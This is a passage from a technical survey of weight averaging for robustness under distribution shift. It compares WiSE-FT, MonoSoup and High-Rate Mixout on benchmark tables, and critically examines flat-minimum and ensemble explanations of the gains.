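If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, this is exactly an ensemble. Let $g(x)$ be the image's encoding, which both networks share, and let $W_0$ and $W_1$ be their final weight matrices. Then

$$g(x)^\top\big[(1-\alpha)W_0+\alpha W_1\big] = (1-\alpha)\,g(x)^\top W_0+\alpha\, g(x)^\top W_1 ,$$

and the right-hand side is the weighted average of the two networks' class scores. When fine-tuning changes every layer, the identity no longer holds, and the method depends on accuracy staying high along the line between the two networks. On ImageNet and all five shifted sets, accuracy at every $\alpha$ was at least as high as the corresponding weighted average of the two endpoints' accuracies.

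The table gives accuracy in per cent for ViT-L/14@336px. For the rows marked "best α", Wortsman and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each column using the test labels, so these figures are upper limits.

| Method | ImageNet | Mean of shifts | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 72.6 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 |
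| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 |
| WiSE-FT, last layer, α = 0.5 | 83.7 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 63.0 | 70.7 | 79.7 |
| WiSE-FT, last layer, best α | 85.3 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 89.8 | 63.0 | 70.7 | 79.7 |
| WiSE-FT, all layers, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 |
| WiSE-FT, all layers, best α | 87.1 | 77.4 | 79.5 | 90.3 | 65.0 | 72.1 | 81.0 |

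Fine-tuning every layer hurt performance under shift the most, but it also produced the best interpolated network. At $\alpha=0.5$, this network beat both endpoints on all six test sets. Its effective robustness, about 28 points by the curve above, is still lower than the zero-shot model's, because the curve predicts higher accuracy under shift for a model with higher ImageNet accuracy.

Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha=0.5$ when nothing is known about the target. For two CLIP models, using the best $\alpha$ instead improved the average of reference and shifted accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Setting $\alpha=0.5$ also raised accuracy on the fine-tuning distribution by 0.6 to 2.8 points across seven datasets, including ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and photos of food, so some of the benefit is ordinary generalisation.

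Other ways of staying near the pretrained weights worked less well. Lower learning rates, shorter training and a penalty on the squared distance from $\theta_0$ all gave points below the curve that WiSE-FT traces as $\alpha$ varies. Only an exponential moving average of the weights matched it, and one version of that average is itself a form of WiSE-FT. If the average starts at $\theta_0$ and has decay $\lambda$, then after $T$ steps it equals

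$$\lambda^T\theta_0 + (1-\lambda^T)\,\hat\theta_T ,$$

where $\hat\theta_T$ is the average of the fine-tuned weights alone. With $\lambda=0.9999$ and 10,000 steps, the pretrained weights still make up 37% of the result.

### Six further shifts

Wortsman and colleagues tested six more shifts. Two use video sets to test whether predictions hold up across similar frames, and two use remakes of the CIFAR-10 test set. FMoW contains satellite images, scored by accuracy in the worst region, and iWildCam contains camera-trap photos, scored by macro F1.

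| Shifted test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | Gain over fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 | 9.0 |
| YTBB-Robust | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 | 23.2 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| FMoW | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 3.5 |
| iWildCam | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 | 6.2 |

Accuracy on the reference distribution fell by at most 0.3 points, and on iWildCam the reference score rose from 52.1 to 55.8. The two largest gains, both on video sets, are the least impressive because the interpolated network still scored below the zero-shot model, so interpolation mostly undid damage from fine-tuning. The iWildCam result is stronger evidence for the method because the interpolated network beat a fine-tuned network that was already far better than the pretrained one.

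### Choosing α without target data

The default works less well for some other pretrained models. The next table orders six of them by how far the zero-shot model outperforms the fine-tuned one under distribution shift. ALIGN and BASIC, like CLIP, were pretrained on images and captions, while ViT-H was pretrained on 300 million labelled images.

| Model | ImageNet, fine-tuned | ImageNet, α = 0.5 | Shifts, zero-shot | Shifts, fine-tuned | Shifts, α = 0.5 | Best α for shifts |
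|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC-L | 87.5 | 87.9 | 84.1 | 76.3 | 83.4 | 0.10–0.20 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | 86.2 | 86.8 | 73.3 | 68.6 | 76.9 | 0.35 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 58.1 | 53.8 | 63.0 | 0.40 |
| BASIC-M | 86.2 | 85.6 | 74.5 | 73.2 | 77.3 | 0.45 |
| ALIGN | 88.2 | 86.3 | 74.6 | 75.0 | 78.4 | 0.45–0.55 |
| ViT-H | 85.4 | 82.9 | 65.3 | 69.8 | 72.1 | 0.60–0.70 |

The best $\alpha$ rises steadily down the table, so the mixture should give more weight to whichever endpoint is better on the target. A developer cannot identify that endpoint without labelled target data. Validation on ImageNet is a biased substitute because it generally leads to a larger $\alpha$ than is best for the shifted sets. For the large CLIP model, ImageNet accuracy peaked at $\alpha$ between 0.60 and 0.70, where accuracy under shift had already fallen to between 74.9% and 76.0%. The default is a reasonable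 compromise, but with it ALIGN lost 1.9 points on ImageNet and ViT-H lost 2.5, and BASIC-L did slightly worse under shift than with no fine-tuning.

### When the pretrained model is weak or the data are few

Singh and colleagues tested WiSE-FT with small fine-tuning sets, using CLIP ViT-B/16. With 1, 5 and about 13 ImageNet images per class, the interpolated networks averaged 57.9%, 58.2% and 58.4% accuracy on the shifted sets. The zero-shot model scored 57.4%, and interpolation with the full training set reached 63.0%. When data are scarce, interpolation therefore adds little to the pretrained model's robustness.

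Interpolation can reduce accuracy when the pretrained model performs poorly on the task. On Camelyon, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from different hospitals, zero-shot CLIP scored 51.6% on the shifted set, close to chance. Fine-tuning on all the data raised this to 94.3%, but interpolating with $\alpha=0.5$ cut it to 70.6%. Source validation data were enough to detect the problem, because in-distribution accuracy fell just as sharply, from 99.5% to 75.7%.

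Singh and colleagues therefore set $\alpha=1$ for CLIP on Camelyon, which is plain fine-tuning. They conclude that WiSE-FT with CLIP was the only method to improve robustness significantly on all three of their datasets, whatever the amount of data, but their Camelyon result involves no interpolation. On the third dataset, iWildCam, they used $\alpha=0.5$, and the method helped even though zero-shot CLIP was poor. The pretrained model must perform better than chance on the target, but it does not have to perform well.

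Many pretrained networks have no zero-shot classifier, so Singh and colleagues first trained a classifier on the fixed features, then fine-tuned the whole network, and interpolated between the two resulting models. This often failed. With MSN, a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels, interpolation lowered accuracy on unseen iWildCam cameras from 39.8% to 34.1% when all the training data were available. With DINO, a similar network, it lowered mean accuracy on the ImageNet shifts from 47.3% to 28.7%, though effective robustness rose from 6.8 to 9.2 points. By the fitted curve, this implies that ImageNet accuracy fell to about 56%, which suggests an error barrier between the two models.

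Interpolation may also add little if fine-tuning has already preserved the pretrained features. In *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023) replaced patches of each training image with patches from other images, and fine-tuned CLIP to keep its original features on the altered images. Applying WiSE-FT interpolation afterwards hardly improved the trade-off between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted datasets.

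### MonoSoup

WiSE-FT shrinks every part of the fine-tuning update by the same factor. MonoSoup, the single-network method from the previous section, shrinks the strong and weak directions of each layer's update by different amounts. If the directions have strengths $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, the method counts the first $k$ as strong and the rest as weak, where $k$ is the effective rank rounded to a whole number:

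$$k \approx \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

An update's effective rank is 10 if it has ten equally strong directions and close to 1 if a single direction dominates. A second variant is the smallest number of directions that together make up a fixed share of the update's squared length, usually 80%.

The weak part's multiplier, $\lambda_{\text{low}}$, combines two signals: the relative strength of the leading weak direction and the weak part's share of the update. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues chose their formula because it is the simplest one that gives 1 when either signal is 1 and equals the other signal when one is 0. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee better accuracy.

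With the 80% threshold, the method can come very close to WiSE-FT. In a layer with many directions, the weak part then holds about 20% of the squared length, so the signal for its share is $\sqrt{0.2}\approx 0.447$. If the signal for relative strength is 0.1, the weak part's multiplier is $0.1+0.9\times 0.447\approx 0.50$. Both multipliers are then 0.50, which is the same as setting $\alpha=0.5$ for that layer. The multipliers differ more in other networks, by about 0.35 on average in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network.

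The results are also close. The table shows four of the 70 CLIP ViT-B/32 networks from the model-soup search, with ImageNet accuracy followed by mean accuracy over the five distribution shifts.

| Network | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT | MonoSoup, automatic | MonoSoup, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on ImageNet | 80.4 / 48.0 | 78.7 / 49.1 | 80.3 / 48.9 | 80.0 / 50.0 |
| Worst on ImageNet | 75.0 / 38.6 | 78.0 / 45.8 | 77.4 / 45.2 | 77.8 / 46.5 |
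| Best under shift | 78.1 / 50.7 | 78.1 / 51.5 | 78.2 / 50.9 | 78.3 / 51.6 |
| Worst under shift | 76.5 / 36.7 | 77.1 / 45.2 | 78.0 / 42.8 | 78.6 / 44.2 |

The automatic version scored below WiSE-FT under shift in all four cases, but WiSE-FT had an advantage because Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues chose its $\alpha$ by accuracy on the shifted sets. The automatic version needs no data, and for the network that was best on ImageNet it kept 1.6 points more ImageNet accuracy than WiSE-FT. On a ConvNeXt, where fine-tuning had improved accuracy under shift rather than harming it, the automatic version added only 0.2 points to that accuracy.

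A comparison on networks that started from CLIP's zero-shot classifier includes soups.

| Method | Fine-tuning runs | ImageNet (%) | Shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 0 | 63.3 | 48.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 78.1 | 46.7 |
| WiSE-FT | 1 | 78.8 | 52.5 |
| MonoSoup | 1 | 78.9 | 53.1 |
| MonoSoup on the average of two networks | 2 | 79.0 | 53.8 |
| Model Stock | 2 | 79.8 | 50.9 |
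| Greedy soup | 48 | 80.4 | 50.8 |
| Uniform soup | 48 | 79.7 | 52.0 |

Both single-network methods slightly outperformed a uniform soup of 48 networks under shift, while the soups kept an advantage of about 1 to 1.5 points on ImageNet. For a developer who cares mainly about shift and has a good zero-shot model, mixing that model back in is therefore far more efficient than training dozens of networks. The advantage is less clear for networks that start from a linear probe, where the uniform soup's 51.4% beat MonoSoup's results for three of the four networks in the previous table.

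Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured MonoSoup at 3.1 seconds on CLIP ViT-B/32, against an estimated 150 minutes to train ten networks for a soup, and report a speed-up of about 2,900 times. But MonoSoup also needs a fine-tuned network, which takes about 15 minutes to train at the same rate, so the speed-up is roughly tenfold unless someone else has already trained it. WiSE-FT takes even less computation than MonoSoup because it only interpolates between two sets of weights.

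### High-Rate Mixout

The pretrained weights can also take part in training. Lee, Cho and Kang introduced Mixout in 2019 for fine-tuning language models. At each training step it picks a random share $r$ of the weights and temporarily puts their pretrained values back. If $\xi$ is a random mask with a 1 for each swapped weight, the network used in that step has weights

$$\theta_\xi = \xi\odot\theta_0 + (1-\xi)\odot\theta ,$$

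where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The finished network uses the mean over all masks, $r\,\theta_0+(1-r)\,\theta$. This has the same form as WiSE-FT with $\alpha = 1-r$, but the values aren't comparable, because the trained weights can move further to compensate for the swaps. Unlike WiSE-FT, Mixout perturbs and restricts the fit during training, which makes it a regulariser in the strict sense.

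Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) found in *High-Rate Mixout* that domain generalisation needs very high swap rates, 0.9 for transformers and 0.8 for a ResNet-50. In the ResNet they swapped whole convolution kernels, which scored 1.6 points higher on OfficeHome than swapping single weights. With dropout instead, accuracy in the same pretrained networks collapsed once the rate exceeded 0.1.

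On DomainBed, they compared the method with ensembles and with DiWA, the uniform soup from the previous section, each built from 18 networks. They report training compute relative to one ERM run.

| Network and method | Training cost | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ERM | 1 | 87.7 | 79.6 | 70.5 | 52.6 | 48.5 | 67.8 |
| ResNet-50, High-Rate Mixout | 0.73 | 87.9 | 79.4 | 72.1 | 58.4 | 47.7 | 69.1 |
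| ResNet-50, DiWA | 18 | 89.2 | 79.8 | 71.7 | 55.7 | 48.4 | 69.0 |
| ResNet-50, ensemble | 18 | 89.1 | 80.0 | 71.8 | 54.1 | 49.1 | 68.8 |
| ViT-S/16, ERM | 1 | 86.0 | 79.8 | 71.1 | 42.3 | 47.5 | 65.4 |
| ViT-S/16, High-Rate Mixout | 0.69 | 86.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 66.3 |
| ViT-S/16, DiWA | 18 | 88.4 | 80.5 | 73.0 | 45.1 | 48.4 | 67.1 |
| ViT-S/16, ensemble | 18 | 87.9 | 81.0 | 73.0 | 43.9 | 49.2 | 67.0 |

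With the ResNet-50, one Mixout run matched a soup of 18 networks, but most of its gain over ERM came from TerraIncognita. On the other four datasets it averaged 71.8%, compared with 71.6% for ERM and 72.3% for DiWA. The TerraIncognita baseline is also noisy, with a standard error of 2.3 points. With the transformer, Mixout achieved a little over half of DiWA's improvement. The ERM scores here are several points higher than in the studies described earlier, so the figures cannot be compared with those in the earlier tables.

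Training takes less computation and memory because the swapped weights need no gradients in that step. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues estimate that this cuts the computation for gradients by up to 45% and the memory for them by up to 90%. The factor of 18 for soups is less certain, because the 18 networks came from a hyperparameter search that a developer might run anyway.

Two further tests on OfficeHome suggest that the changing masks matter, not just closeness to the pretrained weights. A penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights raised the ResNet-50 only from 70.5% to 70.6%, whereas Mixout reached 72.1%. Keeping the mask fixed made training unstable at high rates, and even at a rate of 0.1 the network scored 67.3%, below ERM. Averaging the weights along the Mixout run raised the ResNet-50 to 72.7% but did not help the transformer.

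## The flat-minimum explanation of the robustness gains

SWA and SWAD, which average weights along one training run, came with the same explanation of why they work: the averaged weights lie in a flatter part of the loss surface. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Cha and colleagues built this idea into an argument about unseen domains:

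1. Averaged weights lie in flatter regions than the weights that ordinary training finds.
2. The loss on the target domain can exceed the worst training loss in a neighbourhood of the weights only by an amount that does not depend on the weights.
3. Averaging therefore lowers the loss on the target domain.

The explanation uses the same intuition as SWA, that the test loss is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. Suppose a network has a single weight, and its training loss is a valley that is zero between −1 and 1 and rises steeply outside. Ordinary training stops at 0.9, near the edge, and weight averaging gives 0. If the test loss is shifted left by 0.3, its valley runs from −1.3 to 0.7, which includes 0 but not 0.9. If it is shifted left by 1.5, the valley ends at −0.5 and excludes both. A central position therefore protects only against shifts smaller than the valley's half-width,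 and a change from photographs to sketches may well shift the loss further than that.

### How flat the averaged weights are

Izmailov and colleagues measured flatness by moving away from a solution $\theta$ along rays $\theta + t\,d$, where $d$ is a random unit vector. They followed ten rays from the SWA weights and ten from the ordinary SGD weights, using a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Training loss and test error both rose more slowly along the rays from the SWA weights.

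Every random ray from the SGD weights raised the test error, but moving straight towards the SWA weights lowered it. Along that line, the training loss rose steeply close to the SGD weights, and its lowest point was far from the point with the lowest test error. This is consistent with a shifted valley, but only for test images from the training distribution.

Cha and colleagues extended the measurements to unseen domains. Their measure, the loss gap, is the average rise in loss at distance $\gamma$ from the weights:

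$$\mathcal{F}_\gamma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\|\theta'-\theta\|=\gamma}\big[\mathcal{E}(\theta')-\mathcal{E}(\theta)\big].$$

They estimated the gap from 100 random points on PACS, first using the loss on the source domains and then the loss on the unseen domain. SWA had a smaller gap than ERM on average, and SWAD had the smallest gap in every comparison. They also plotted the loss on planes through three sets of weights, as Izmailov and colleagues had done, and found their average near the centre of the low-loss region on both the source and unseen domains.

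These results support the claim that averaging finds flatter regions. However, the loss gap is an average over random directions, and the argument depends on the worst direction. Cha and colleagues chose the average because a finite sample gives an unbiased estimate of it but not of the worst case. The two can differ greatly. For example, if a network has 23 million weights and its loss curves upwards in only one direction, a random step raises the loss on average by about one 23-millionth as much as a step of the same length in that direction.

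### The bound on target loss

Suppose there are $I$ source domains $D_1,\dots,D_I$ with $m$ training examples in total, and a target domain $T$. The robust training loss is the highest training loss within distance $\gamma$ of the weights:

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}_D^{\gamma}(\theta)=\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma}\hat{\mathcal{E}}_D(\theta+\Delta).$$

Theorem 1 of Cha and colleagues states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the target loss of any weights $\theta$ satisfies

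$$\mathcal{E}_T(\theta) < \hat{\mathcal{E}}_D^{\gamma}(\theta) + \frac{1}{2I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathrm{Div}(D_i,T) + \max_{k}\sqrt{\frac{v_k\ln(m/v_k)+\ln(N/\delta)}{m}} .$$

- The robust training loss is the only term that depends on the weights. It is small if the training loss is low throughout the neighbourhood.
- The divergence $\mathrm{Div}(D_i,T)$ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to any one set of inputs.
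- The confidence term allows for the limited number of training examples. The proof covers the $d$-dimensional weight space with $N=\lceil(\mathrm{diam}(\Theta)/\gamma)^d\rceil$ small balls, where $\mathrm{diam}(\Theta)$ is the width of the space. The VC dimension $v_k$ measures how flexibly the networks in ball $k$ can fit data.

Theorem 2 concerns the weights $\hat\theta^{\gamma}$ that minimise the robust training loss. It compares their target loss with the lowest target loss that any weights could achieve, and shows that the difference is at most

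$$\Big[\hat{\mathcal{E}}_D^{\gamma}(\hat\theta^{\gamma})-\min_{\theta}\hat{\mathcal{E}}_D(\theta)\Big] + \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathrm{Div}(D_i,T) + \text{two confidence terms}.$$

The bracketed term is the loss added by requiring flatness, measured as the gap between the lowest robust loss and the lowest ordinary training loss. If this gap is small and the domains are similar, minimising the robust loss gives nearly the best possible network for the target. But SWAD does not minimise the robust loss. Cha and colleagues describe it as a heuristic approximation with no guarantee of finding a flat minimum, so Theorem 2 does not apply to it directly.

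### Weaknesses of the bound

The divergence term alone can make the bound uninformative. The theorem assumes losses between 0 and 1, and half the divergence can reach 1. This happens on PACS when sketches are the target domain, because the set of all sketches has probability 1 in that domain and 0 in the other three. The bound on the target loss is then at least 1, which the loss cannot exceed anyway.

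Ramé and colleagues object that the flatness and divergence terms do not interact. More flatness lowers the bound by the same amount whether the shift is large, small or absent, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a special benefit under shift. But SWAD's actual gain was about four times as large on ImageNet-R as on ImageNet. Combining SWAD with CORAL, which tries to reduce the differences between domains, worked better than using either alone, which is consistent with a sum of separate terms.

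The theorem also assumes that one labelling function holds in every domain, which excludes correlation shift. Cha and colleagues made this assumption for simplicity and note that a term for labelling differences is easy to add. Flatness would not reduce that term either, so the extended bound would give no reason to expect averaging to help when a misleading cue's correlation with the label reverses.

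The confidence term grows without limit as the radius $\gamma$ goes to zero, although it should approach the ordinary confidence term for ERM. Cha and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to the union bound, which adds up the chances of failure over all $N$ balls, rather than to robust minimisation itself. This is fair, because a loose bound does not make the underlying claim false. But the term is also very large at ordinary radii. With 23 million weights, a weight space 100 times as wide as the radius, and the roughly 6,000 training images of a PACS run, $N$ alone contributes about 133 to the bound, while the loss cannot exceed 1.

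The divergence and confidence terms are the same for any two networks trained on the same data, so they cancel if one compares the networks' bounds at the same radius. The network with the lower robust loss then has the lower upper bound on its target loss, though its target loss is not necessarily lower.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

If flatness causes the gains, a method that seeks it directly should also produce them. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, tries to minimise the robust training loss. Each training step has three parts:

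1. Compute the gradient $g$ at the current weights $\theta$.
2. Move uphill to $\theta+\rho\,g/\lVert g\rVert$, which is approximately the worst point within distance $\rho$.
3. Compute the gradient at that point and use it to update the original weights $\theta$.

SAM therefore needs two gradient computations per step instead of one. Cha and colleagues tested SAM on DomainBed, alone and with SWAD. The table shows percentage accuracy on unseen domains.

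| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, rerun by Cha and colleagues | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 44.0 | 64.2 |
| SAM | 85.8 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 64.5 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| SAM with SWAD | 87.1 | 78.5 | 69.9 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 65.5 |

Cha and colleagues count SAM's 1.2-point gain over the published ERM mean of 63.3% as support for their theory. Against their own rerun of ERM, SAM gains only 0.3 points, largely because it did poorly on TerraIncognita, a dataset of camera-trap images. On the other four datasets, SAM beat ERM by an average of 1.5 points but trailed SWAD by 1.3.

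They also point out that the methods rank in the same order by mean accuracy as by flatness: SWAD, SWA, SAM and ERM. This is weak evidence, because it involves so few methods and they measured flatness only on PACS. On VLCS, SAM had the highest accuracy of the four and SWA the lowest.

The loss gap on PACS indicates that SAM found less flat minima than SWAD, so the flatness account could still explain why SAM did worse. Ramé and colleagues obtained a different result with another measure, the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss in all directions. They trained on three OfficeHome domains and tested on the fourth, art. On both training and test data, SAM was about as flat as a moving average of the weights, or flatter, but it was less accurate on art. Combining the two gave the flattest networks, but these were less accurate than the moving average alone.

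The combination is therefore harder to explain. Cha and colleagues conjecture that SAM restricts how much the weights vary during training, which leaves SWAD with less diverse networks to average. Ramé and colleagues found evidence for this when they compared checkpoints, since two from a SAM run made more similar predictions than two from an ordinary run. SAM also reduced the benefit of averaging separate runs. On art, a single network scored 62.9% with ordinary training and 63.5% with SAM, but an average of 20 networks scored 67.3% with ordinary training and 66.7% with SAM. The conjecture is plausible, but it implies that the benefit of averaging depends on something besides flatness.

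A later comparison, Schapiro and Zhao's *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), is more favourable to SAM. They tested SAM and seven variants on four small benchmarks, including rotated digits and school portraits from different decades. They report average relative improvements over the standard optimiser Adam of 4.76% for SAM and 8.01% for the best variants. In absolute terms, SAM gained 3.4 percentage points on average, and about two thirds of the total gain came from one dataset, digits with brighter pixels. The SAM runs also used a learning rate ten times that of the Adam baseline, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeking flatness.

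### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised the more basic problem that both flat and sharp minima can represent the same function. For example, a toy network that multiplies a positive input by $b$ and then by $a$ can be trained to turn an input of 1 into 2, with loss $(ab-2)^2/2$. At any solution, the curvature is $b^2$ in the direction of $a$ and $a^2$ in the direction of $b$, so the trace of the Hessian is 5 for $a=2, b=1$ and about 400 for $a=20, b=0.1$. Both networks double every positive input, so they make the same errors on every test set.

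In a network whose units output zero for negative inputs, multiplying all the weights of one layer by $\alpha$ and dividing those of the next by $\alpha$ leaves the output unchanged. Dinh and colleagues proved that this rescaling can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the steepest direction, arbitrarily large. It can also raise the worst-case loss in a neighbourhood of the weights. If one layer's weights are small enough, the neighbourhood includes the point where they are all zero and the network gives the same output for every input. The robust loss in Theorem 1 is then at least as high as the loss of the best constant prediction, although the network is as accurate as before.

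Batch normalisation (BN) allows another kind of weight rescaling. When a BN layer uses batch statistics, multiplying the weights before it by a constant greater than one has essentially no effect on its output but makes the loss less sensitive to a step of fixed size in those weights. Cha and colleagues used frozen BN, which rules out this kind of rescaling but not rescaling between layers.

The objection rules out a general law that flat minima generalise better, unless the measure of flatness accounts for the scale of the weights. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) points out that existing flatness-based bounds remain sensitive to rescaling. Flatness may still be relevant, though, since no one rescales networks in this way during training, and weights from the same run usually have similar scales. This makes comparing SWAD with ERM from the same pretrained network less arbitrary than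 the toy example.

One remedy is adaptive sharpness, which allows each weight to change in proportion to its size. In the toy network, this multiplies each curvature by the square of the corresponding weight, giving a total of 8 for both solutions. Another remedy is relative flatness, which separates a network into a feature extractor and a final model. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) describes experiments on networks that generalise only long after they have fitted their training data. Relative flatness consistently predicted when the networks began to generalise, and steering them away from flat solutions delayed it. These results are evidence for flatness, but they concern ordinary rather than out-of-distribution generalisation.

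### Sharpness and accuracy across many networks

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts accuracy. It considered a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates closely with test error, and a weak one, that the flattest networks generalise well even if some sharp ones do too. Neither hypothesis held in any of the main experiments.

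One experiment measured sharpness in the original CLIP network and the 71 fine-tuned versions from the model-soup search. Sharpness did not identify the most accurate networks on ImageNet, and the flatter networks consistently had higher error on ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-A. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to high learning rates, which tend to lead to flatter minima but in fine-tuning also destroy pretrained features that help under shift.

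They also examined 50 BERT language models, fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. On one out-of-distribution test, the models' error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, but the rank correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04. Results from small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 gave the flatness explanation more support. Sharpness and test error correlated strongly among networks trained with the same data augmentation, but not across the whole collection, and the pattern was less clear on corrupted images.

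These experiments compared only individual networks, so a soup could still be flatter than the networks in it, and more accurate for that reason. In the collection behind the CLIP result, choosing the flattest network would have been a poor way to prepare for a shift, but averaging raised accuracy under shift by about 3 points or more. Any benefit of flatness there must therefore be specific to averaging.

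The best measure of sharpness may also depend on the data. In a simple regression model that Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed, one form of average-case sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the corresponding worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute coefficient. The sum predicts test error well when most of the true coefficients are zero, while the largest predicts it better when few are zero.

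### What survives

Averaging moves weights towards the centre of a low-loss region, where random changes do less harm. This plausibly explains the in-distribution gains, and the gains under shifts that move the loss surface only a little. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that flatness is sufficient for robustness. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found that flatness does not always ensure good generalisation even without distribution shift. For some two-layer networks, flatness provably implies generalisation. For others, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, but methods that minimise sharpness can still find good ones, so flatness cannot be the only reason those methods work.

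Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, offer a formula that gives flatness a more limited role. They assume that the source and target domains come from the same pool of possible domains. If training uses $K$ source domains and the final weights carry random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected loss above the optimum is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2K}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\bar H^{-1}\Sigma_g\big)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\bar H\big).$$

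Here $\bar H$ is the average Hessian and $\Sigma_g$ measures how much the gradients of different domains differ at the optimum. Lower curvature reduces the second term but increases the first, because these differences can shift the weights a long way in a flat direction. For a single weight, three source domains, gradients with variance 1 and $\sigma=0.1$, the excess loss is 16.7 at a curvature of 0.01, 0.06 at a curvature of 6, and 0.50 at a curvature of 100, so the flattest of the three minima has the highest excess loss.

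Ballas and Diou designed a training method that seeks both flatness and agreement between domains, and it set a new record on DomainBed. The formula is most accurate when there are many source domains, but DomainBed provides only three to five. The formula also covers the removal of jitter. Averaging $M$ independent noisy versions of the weights divides $\sigma^2$ by $M$, which lowers the excess loss even if the curvature stays the same. Some of the apparent benefit of flatness may therefore come from removing jitter, and the accuracy gains alone cannot separate the two effects.

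## The ensemble explanation of the robustness gains

An ensemble is usually more accurate than its members because networks that make different mistakes partly cancel each other's errors. Ramé and colleagues use this to explain the robustness gains of weight averaging, as an alternative to the flatness account. They argue that averaging the weights of similar networks gives nearly the same outputs as averaging their predictions, so weight averaging should reduce error under the same kinds of shift as an ensemble does.

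### Why a weight average resembles an ensemble

Let $\theta_{\text{WA}}$ be the mean of $M$ sets of weights, and let $\Delta_m = \theta_m - \theta_{\text{WA}}$ be the deviation of network $m$ from it. For small deviations, a Taylor expansion gives

$$f(x;\theta_m) = f(x;\theta_{\text{WA}}) + \nabla f(x;\theta_{\text{WA}})^\top \Delta_m + O(\lVert\Delta_m\rVert^2).$$

Averaging the left-hand side over all $M$ networks gives the ensemble's output. On the right, the first-order terms cancel, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. This leaves

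$$f_{\text{ENS}}(x) = f_{\text{WA}}(x) + O(\Delta^2), \qquad \Delta = \max_m \lVert\Delta_m\rVert .$$

The remainder shrinks quickly as the weight settings get closer. In the toy network from the first section, the ensemble doubled the input and the weight average multiplied it by 2.25. With the closer settings $a=1.6, b=1.4$ and $a=1.4, b=1.6$, the ensemble multiplies the input by 2.24 and the weight average still multiplies it by 2.25. The deviations from the average weights are a fifth as large as before, and the remainder has fallen from 0.25 to 0.01, a twenty-fifth of its earlier size.

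The derivation does not specify how close the sets of weights must be, because the remainder also depends on how strongly the network's output curves between them. In practice, Ramé and colleagues therefore relax the condition to linear mode connectivity and check by experiment that the averaged network still behaves like the ensemble.

### Bias, variance and covariance

Imagine repeating the whole training procedure many times, with new samples of source data, random seeds and hyperparameters. Let $\bar f(x)$ be the mean prediction over all these runs. For a target example $x$ with label $y$, define

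$$\text{bias} = y-\bar f(x), \qquad \text{var} = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x;\theta)-\bar f(x))^2\big], \qquad \text{cov} = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x;\theta)-\bar f(x))(f(x;\theta')-\bar f(x))\big],$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights of two networks in the same average. With squared loss, the expected error of one network is bias² + var. Ramé and colleagues combined an older formula for ensembles with the Taylor argument to obtain the expected error of a weight average on the target domain:

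$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}_T(\theta_{\text{WA}})\big] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}\Big] + O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

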